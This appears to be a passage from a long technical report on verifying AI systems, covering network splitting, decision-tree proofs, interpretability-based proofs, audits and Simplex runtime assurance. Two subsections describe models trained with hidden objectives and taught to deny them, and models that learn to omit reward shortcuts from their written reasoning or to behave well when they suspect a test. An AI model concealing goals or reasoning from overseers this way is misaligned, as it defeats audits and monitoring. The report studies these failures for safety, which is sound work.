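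Splitting a network helps mainly by reducing the memory the verifier needs. NeuralSAT could handle the 20-layer ResNet whole, so CoVeNN left it undivided and proved the same number of properties. On the deeper ResNets, both verifiers ran out of memory when the network was not split. CoVeNN divided the 110-layer network, which has over a million neurons, into three parts. With 706,000 parameters, that network is still far smaller than the VGG16 classifier that α,β-CROWN verified whole in the competition.

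Tightening the ranges also takes time. CoVeNN did best when it tried to tighten the ranges of 128 neurons in each round. It proved 83 properties with 64 neurons, because it tightened too little, and at most 92 with 256, because the extra checks often used up the hour.

Cutting a network can also make a true property impossible to prove. Suppose the cut in the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), comes just before the addition. The ranges at the cut, 0 to 1 for each number, are already exact, so they can't be tightened to improve on the loose limit of 2 that separate ranges gave before. A contract that also described how the numbers are related would solve this, but it would mean more work for the verifier.

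These contracts are also less reusable than the one for the car's brakes. Each set of ranges applies only to the inputs in one problem, such as small changes to one photograph, so CoVeNN has to find new ranges for the next photograph. The contracts don't make the network more transparent either, since nobody has to know what the numbers at the cut represent.

### When one large network is easier

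Building a system from several small networks avoids the need to divide a trained one, but it can make the system harder for verification tools to handle. An example from the verification competition is a learned index, which predicts where a database has stored a record. The original design is a tree of small networks. The system uses the first network's rough prediction to choose which second-stage network will make the final prediction.

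The people who prepared the test problems explained, as Ladner and colleagues report, that verification tools could not conveniently handle the "switch" that chooses the second network, and that some did not support it at all. They therefore trained a single, larger network to do the same job and asked competitors to verify that instead.

In principle, a verifier could handle the switch between networks by splitting the problem into cases. If the first network's prediction could select any of three second-stage networks for a certain range of database keys, the verifier could check one small network in each of three cases, much as branch and bound does when it splits on a neuron. But the tools were designed for one network made of standard layers. The specification language introduced in 2026 partly removes this obstacle by allowing a problem to refer to several networks, though the learned-index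 problems in that year's competition still used the single large network.

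## Decision trees and other models that people can read

A decision tree is among the easiest AI models to verify, even though it consists entirely of switches and verification tools badly handled the switch that chose between the learned index's small networks. Each branch compares one input with a fixed number, and the result determines which branch comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. The cases that reach a given leaf form a box, meaning a range of values for each input, and the answer is the same everywhere in the box.

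### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Suppose a tree decides whether a car brakes, given the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed v, which never exceeds 30 metres per second. Its engineers want to prove that the car always brakes if the distance is less than v²/10 + 2 metres, the same margin as in the earlier planner's contract. The tree has four leaves:

| Leaf | Distance | Speed | Action | Hardest case | Distance needed | Result |
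|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 15 m | Any | Brake | None | None | Passes |
| 2 | 15 m or more | Under 10 m/s | Don't brake | 15 m at 10 m/s | 12 m | Passes |
| 3 | 15 to 60 m | 10 m/s or more | Brake | None | None | Passes |
| 4 | 60 m or more | 10 m/s or more | Don't brake | 60 m at 30 m/s | 92 m | Fails |

The car can't break the rule at leaves 1 and 3 because it brakes there. At the other two, the car needs more distance to stop the faster it goes, so the engineers only have to check the shortest distance and highest speed that each leaf covers. Leaf 4 fails because a car 60 metres from an obstacle at 30 m/s would not brake. Changing 60 to 92 in the tree fixes this, and the engineers can confirm it by checking the leaves again.

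Verifying a decision tree with 1,000 leaves takes 1,000 checks, one for each leaf, whereas each neuron in a neural network that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to check. A person can also follow a proof of the tree at this size.

### Many trees at once

For difficult predictions, engineers usually add up the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

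Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether the total of several trees' outputs can ever be positive is NP-complete, as verification is for ReLU networks. Their proof also uses logic puzzles. For a puzzle with 13 conditions, such as "a or not b or c", it uses one small tree per condition, which returns 1 if the condition is true and −13 if it is false. An input that satisfies every condition gets a total of 13, but one that breaks any condition gets at most 12 − 13 = −1. Deciding whether the total can be positive is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

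Each tree in this proof has at most three comparisons on any path, so anyone could read it. Verification is difficult because the trees share their inputs, and a verifier must find one input that satisfies them all.

As with neural networks, many practical cases are manageable. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. The times grew exponentially with model size, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. Replacing a network with a large ensemble may therefore make verification little easier. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that finding the smallest input change that would alter an ensemble's answer is also NP-complete, whether the ensemble consists of trees or small neural networks.

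### Turning a neural network into a tree

A single tree can still do a surprising amount. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, and the result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Neural networks learn good policies more easily than trees do. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then used it to teach a tree. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

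1. Run the network and record which action it takes in each situation.
2. Train a tree to imitate those actions.
3. Let the tree take control. It will make mistakes and reach new situations, so record what the network would have done there.
4. Train a new tree on all the records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly. Repeat, and keep the best tree.

With the weighting, the tree doesn't have to match the network where the choice hardly affects the reward, so it can be smaller. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (branches and leaves together) that played the video game Pong perfectly, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

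| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What Bastani and colleagues proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes don't alter the action in five situations |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No property reported |

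The simplified Pong result best illustrates what a readable model adds. The tree had played perfectly in every test, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues examined the case, saw that the tree was choosing a clearly bad action in one region, and added a branch to correct it. The verifier then took less than five seconds to prove that the new tree never loses. A neural network would have been much harder to repair by hand. The original network did not have this fault, though, so the conversion to a tree introduced it.

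In Atari Pong, it took under three seconds to measure how far the inputs could change around each situation without altering the decision tree's action. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds to do the same for a network in four of the five situations, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have since improved so much that this gap is now mainly of historical interest.

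The half-cheetah tree lost only about 4% of the network's reward, but it has nearly 5,000 leaves. A computer could quickly check every leaf against a rule about a single decision, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of deep VIPER trees in general, because people can't do the calculations themselves. Muehlhauser, at MIRI, asked whether systems stay transparent as they grow. Trees do not, and they become unreadable long before they become hard to check.

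### Proofs about behaviour over time

A proof about one decision is much easier than a proof about hundreds in a row. The verifier starts with a box of possible situations and splits it along the boundaries between the tree's leaves. It then uses a model of the physics to calculate where each piece goes next, and splits the results again. If every piece split in two at each step, there would be about a trillion pieces after 40 steps.

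In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) get much further than earlier work on trees by discarding pieces that lie inside others. They tested six policies for the pole and cart, all with nearly perfect rewards, including three trees trained by VIPER's method. They proved all six safe for 10 steps, the length of the 2018 proof, but could not prove any safe for 200. They found actual failures before step 200 in two of the VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of revealing the problem.

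They also used failed proofs to improve the policies. When the verifier finds a possible failure, their program works backwards to the situations that led to it and gives the tree extra training there. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, none of 12 initial policies could be proved to succeed from every starting position. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always gets out within 200 steps. Without the extra training on failures, the same loop produced 46 proofs.

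The pole task was harder. The average proof grew from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but no run reached 200 steps, and 40 of 48 ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. The task has only four inputs and a three-node tree can play it well, which suggests that a proof about a walking robot is a long way off. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still regard the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deploying neural policies, so verification remains unsolved for the alternative to trees as well.

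### Readable programs

Language models can also produce readable policies by writing a controller as an ordinary program. The model is opaque, but it isn't part of the finished controller, so a proof doesn't have to cover it.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill, which flattens a hot slab by passing it repeatedly between rollers. They used an automatic solver to check 174 of these controllers for three safety properties. The solver proved that none of them would ever make the steel thinner than the target, exceed the permitted reduction in one pass, or request a negative reduction. The full set of checks took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

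However, the controller with the highest reward stalled in 5 of 42 unfamiliar cases. In one, it had to reduce a slab to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick to finish in one pass. The controller requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulated mill ignored because it was under 1 mm. This repeated on every pass until the time ran out. The relevant code is only a few lines long, but to spot the fault, a reader would also have to know that the mill ignores small reductions.

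None of the specifications required the controller to make progress, and Siboni and colleagues note that adding one line would have exposed the fault. The proofs also covered the controller's requests but not the resulting forces. Over 81 test cases, this controller exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for a simple handwritten one.

An error in how their verification tool translated Python for the solver produced false proofs of a fourth property for 63 controllers, which they noticed only when they ran the tool on the whole collection. Readable programs are therefore easier to verify only as far as the verifier handles their language correctly. This tool also could not analyze how the controllers read a list of permitted actions, which left many properties to random testing.

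### Whether readable models are accurate enough

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against the common practice of using a second model to explain an opaque one. If the second model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of its explanations are wrong.

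Rudin also rejects the belief that readable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. She reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. A verifier or a judge could check such a list in minutes.

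When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on fixed data varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it led her team to correct the data and abandon false assumptions. In a statement to the US Senate, she said that new readable models for predicting loan defaults were as accurate as deep learning and could fit on an index card.

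Newer evidence somewhat weakens the accuracy claim. Researchers have built large neural networks that are pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such network, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for a standard boosted ensemble. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that a later version, TabPFN-3, beat boosted trees on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

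Boosted ensembles are too large to read, so these results don't directly measure how much accuracy a model that fits on an index card loses. But a readable model that only matches boosted trees probably now gives up a few points of accuracy. Rudin could reply that tests on fixed datasets leave out the benefit she saw in New York, where people improved the data because they understood the model. That benefit could easily outweigh a few points, but it will vary from project to project.

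Rudin's argument depends on each input having a meaning of its own, like age or payment history and unlike a single pixel. Kantchelian and colleagues compared several kinds of model on handwritten digits and found that tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to fool with small changes, even easier than a neural network, despite their competitive accuracy. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but she believes designers can make these models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

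All the policies in this section receive positions, speeds or similar measurements rather than images. In practice, a neural network usually supplies these measurements. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes recent work on video games that relies on a deep network to identify the objects on screen. As with the car's planner, a proof about the readable policy doesn't cover objects the network misses.

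For speech and open-ended language, nobody has a readable model that performs nearly as well as today's neural networks. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone (2026) argues that companies often keep models secret when they could explain them, but he accepts that deep learning and language models are hard to explain, even for the engineers who built them.

### Whether readers find the faults

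People may not notice what is wrong with a model even when it is small enough to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

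Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but no more likely to follow it when it was right. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

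Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown its workings corrected mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. A verifier's counterexample can direct attention in a similar way. The researchers working on simplified Pong found the bad branch after the verifier's output showed them where to look.

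These participants were not engineers, and they spent minutes on the task rather than weeks. There is also some evidence in the other direction. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicting bicycle demand made smaller errors on average with a transparent model than with an opaque one. The difference was consistent across conditions, but the paper presents it only as a descriptive trend.

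Training in formal methods helps people check specifications less than one might hope. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them experienced in formal methods, to judge whether a specification guaranteed that a robot team would win a game of capture the flag. They showed each specification as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time, and the format made no significant difference. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

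People who supervise AI agents have similar trouble with records in plain language. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the steps of an agent that operates a computer and missed small errors with large effects. A new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They also felt confident but missed defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

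## What inspecting a trained network's internals adds to the evidence

Rules, decision trees and short programs are readable because someone chose a readable form for them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with an ordinary trained network and try to explain how its parts produce its outputs. If they succeed, their description may let a verifier skip most of the cases it would otherwise have to check.

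### Shorter proofs from a description of the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the internals of a very small transformer to help prove how well it performs. The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all of them. Accuracy measured this way averaged 99.92% across 151 networks trained from different random starting values. But the method takes about 140 trillion operations, and with ten numbers instead of four there would be about 10^18 inputs.

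They then worked out how the network finds its answer. Its attention step gives each number a weight and passes on a weighted average. Each increase of one in a number's size multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much weight as 37. The network then copies the number with the most weight, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Even knowing only that attention takes an average shortens the proof a great deal. Suppose the input is 7, 25, 40, 12. Simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number include 7, 7, 40, 12 and 25, 25, 40, 12. If neither 7s alone nor 25s alone cause an error in the averaging step, a mixture of them can't either. So if the network returns 40 for every simpler input of this kind, it must also return 40 for the original. The number of cases now scales with 64^3 instead of 64^4, and the computer can calculate many shared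 quantities once.

Shorter proofs use more of the description. Because the weights rise steadily with the size of the number, a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and use the worst case in the group for each of them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
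| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees fall even though the networks are the same, because an answer counts as wrong unless it can be proved right.

The last two rows differ only in how the proof adds up its worst cases. Suppose the goal is a lower limit for the sum of y and −y + e, where y is between 0 and 10 and e is between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, because the y terms cancel. But adding the lowest values of the two parts, 0 and −10.1, gives −10.1, because it takes y to be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues first move the −y into the other part, where it cancels. The lowest values are then 0 and −0.1, which give the right limit. This step requires knowing that the second part depends mainly on y, which was learned by studying the mechanism.

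Across 102 ways of writing the proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The strength of the guarantee also depended on how well the proof's description fit the network. Some proofs replaced the network's attention scores with a single simple pattern, and these tended to give stronger guarantees for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern, without being any longer.

### Small errors that add up

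No description fits a trained network exactly, so a proof that relies on one has to allow for the difference. If nobody knows how the small errors combine, the proof must assume that they all have the same sign. A thousand errors of 0.01 each could add up to 10, and the proof has to allow for that total even though it would usually be around 0.3 if the signs varied at random.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny network, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. One simple pattern describes the product very well. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks.

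The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce these proofs automatically using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the numbers at many layers of a model using a shared set of features. The error limit at each layer is the previous layer's limit multiplied by K, the most the layer can magnify a difference, plus any error the layer adds. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the limit passes 10 after ten layers. In experiments on small language models, the method gave meaningful limits within a single layer of one type but none for a whole model.

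Part of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. Penalising these interactions while training the crosscoder made the description much simpler. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full description's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. This reduces the number of combinations a proof has to cover, but the error is still far too large for a proof about the model.

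One alternative is to give up the guarantee and study how the errors typically behave. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks averages, variances and more detailed statistics from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage also grew for rarer events, where testing is weakest. But it gives only an estimate, with no bound on the error for a particular network, and the networks studied had random weights instead of trained ones.

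Trained networks are harder to understand, even when they are very small. The same group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), released a collection of small trained networks in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. For a 10-parameter network that picks out the smaller of two numbers, they derived an error rate of about one in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. Another network has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do, but most of the others have too many connections to untangle. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described models of this kind as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

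### Using proofs to test explanations

Compact proofs may be more useful for now as a check on interpretability research than as a way to verify products. Researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how small networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both explanations had missed. For permutations of five objects, their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

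In a compact proof, the proof program checks the explanation against the network's actual weights, so a mistaken explanation can lead only to a weak guarantee or a slow proof, not to a false guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, partly because a good explanation should be both accurate and short. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as an open question how far to trust an explanation when several fit the same behaviour.

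Ordinary checks on explanations can be badly misleading. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces a certain behaviour, by removing components for as long as the outputs on some sample inputs barely change. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead ran a verifier on the circuit and the full network side by side. It had to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a small region around the samples, so every circuit found this way passes. Most circuits found by sampling did not:

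| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

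Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so compact, reliable explanations did exist, but finding them took longer.

Hadad and colleagues also show how a circuit can look as small as possible when it isn't. Suppose a network computes b + a − a. Removing either of the last two terms changes the answer, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the answer unchanged.

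Researchers usually read a language model's features from a stand-in, which is a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found in five model families that slight changes to an input could replace many of the features the stand-in shows. Some of this may reflect real changes in the models, since mild rewording changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to compute an upper bound on how far a stand-in can differ from the part of GPT-2 it imitates, for all inputs in a small region. The bounds were substantial and grew in later layers. Searches for inputs with large differences found the same growth, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't explain it.

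Training one stand-in on the verifier's bounds cut the proved limit on the difference by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff hope to cover a whole model with a chain of contracts, one for each block. The regions they can handle are still too small, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2.

Information from inside a network can speed up a proof even if no person understands that information. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) look for conditions on the input that guarantee a certain classification. They record which neurons are on for a sample input and require some of them to stay on. The resulting condition may cover fewer inputs, but the solver has fewer cases to consider, much as it does with stable neurons. Fixing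 neurons this way let the solver finish some problems that had previously timed out.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models readable by removing most of their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

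"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. It covers 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, it reports the smallest circuit found that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention step copies the type to the end of the text.

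Another circuit shows how inspecting a model's internals can add to testing. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. When they tested this, the complete model failed on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Tests on short lists would not have revealed the failure. As in the analysis of quicksort, they knew which inputs to try because they understood the mechanism.

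Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the tasks were chosen because they seemed simple. Larger sparse models were more capable and easier to interpret, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

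Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to mirror an ordinary one, with translations between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary. They did not test whether sparse language models are also easier to verify. That seems plausible, because deleting small weights helped Xiao and colleagues verify image networks.

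Finding small circuits for chosen tasks doesn't show how much of the whole model people can explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined weights one at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight there had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

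| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a reliable rule. But 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had none, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

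### Audits for hidden objectives

Finding out whether a large language model has a specific problem is a more realistic aim than fully understanding it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting a problem. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, including what those models were known to favour by mistake. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the trained model without knowing what was wrong with it.

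Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, probing the model with unusual prompts, and reading features with a sparse autoencoder, a stand-in like those described above. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data alone may have been enough for a patient team. The sample was also small, with one model and four teams.

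*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, makes a broader comparison using 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that use the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only prompts and answers, especially those that had another model generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so part of the difficulty is in using the tools' results.

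### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text is the easiest part of such a model to inspect, because people and automatic monitors can read it without special tools. But nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation that determines the answer.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without taking fewer of them. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned would then think the training had worked. Developers who want to use written reasoning as evidence of safety therefore have to show both what it contains and how they treated it during training.

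Reasoning that people can still read may also reveal problems with the tests themselves. For example, a model may write that it suspects it is being tested on whether it behaves as its developers intend. Its good behaviour in that test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave when it has no such suspicion.

### Proofs and evidence

Developers often justify trust in a system with an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Few of the results above could serve as proofs in such a case. The guarantees from Gross and colleagues and from the permutation networks are proofs about accuracy on every possible input, but only for tiny networks. Hadad and colleagues and Ladner and Althoff prove that a simplified version stays close to part or all of a network in small regions. This supports a claim that an explanation is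 faithful in those regions, but a claim that the network is safe would need its own proof.

ARC's estimates, the sparse circuits, the audits and the written reasoning are evidence instead. It is strongest when it exposes a fault, because anyone can then run the model and confirm the fault, as with the long nested lists. Finding no fault is harder to interpret. The team that could only send prompts to Marks and colleagues' model did not find the model's objective, and might have passed it as safe. An audit that finds no problem should therefore come with a record of how often the same auditors, with the same access and tools, find planted problems.

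## Building a verified structure around an unverified network

When neither proofs nor audits can show that a network is safe, engineers can restrict what it can do. Boeing's engineers did this with the helicopter's camera software, which they left unverified inside a verified boundary. Runtime assurance extends the idea to the controller. An untrusted controller operates the machine, and a simple backup takes over if the machine gets too close to an accident.

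### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. When the high-performance controller is a neural network, they work like this:

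1. The network proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still prevent an accident after that action.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the action. If not, the backup takes control.
4. Once the machine is well clear of the danger, the network gets control back.

In one example, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup applies the brakes, which respond after 0.5 seconds and then slow the car at 5 m/s². The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The backup must take over by the time the gap has shrunk to 50 metres, whatever the network proposes. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds however large or opaque the network is.

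A real monitor has to switch a little earlier. If it checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so at a gap of 51 metres the monitor can't safely wait for the next check. The 50-metre figure is also correct only if the car holds its speed until the brakes respond. If the network's last command made the car accelerate at 3 m/s² during that half-second, the car would need nearly 57 metres to stop.

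Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the assumptions behind such a proof. For the car, they are roughly these:

- Any action the monitor approves leaves the car in a safe state, meaning one from which the backup can still prevent an accident.
- The car starts in a safe state, and from every safe state the backup has an action that leads to another one.
- The car stays within the conditions for which engineers established these two facts.

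Every action then either has the monitor's approval or comes from the backup, so the car never leaves the safe states.

Suppose the distance sensor overstates the gap by 5 metres. When the monitor reads 50 metres, the true gap is 45. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 35 metres when it needs 40, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The monitor and the backup worked as designed and the arithmetic is still correct, but the measured distance was wrong. If the sensor's contract limits the error to 5 metres, engineers can restore the proof by switching to the backup at a reading of 55 metres, but if nobody can limit the error, no margin is enough to prove that the car will stop in time.

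Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component "may still contain surprises" and aims to stop them from affecting safety. This requires a backup simple enough to verify and safe in every situation where it might take over. Hard braking, for example, is a good response to a stationary obstacle but could cause a rear-end collision on a busy motorway.

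### What the backup costs

A backup designed for the worst case takes over more often than it needs to. If the car's engineers can guarantee only 2.5 m/s² of braking because the road might be wet, the stopping distance rises to 90 metres, and the backup will take over at that distance even on a dry day. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this with a design that calculates the safe region from current conditions while the machine is running and chooses between several backups. The design kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

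Switching back can also be slow. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a ground robot stayed within the required 0.9 metres of its path. But the design used a dwell time of 12.45 seconds to make switching safe, and this left the backup in charge for long periods.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, interfered little with a simulated drone's untrusted controllers, which were in charge for more than 96% of 104 hours of flight. Backups took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly but the computer did not run the backup program soon enough. Any proof that the backup can recover the drone assumes that it starts on time. The researchers believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee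 when a program runs, would prevent these crashes.

### Records from aircraft

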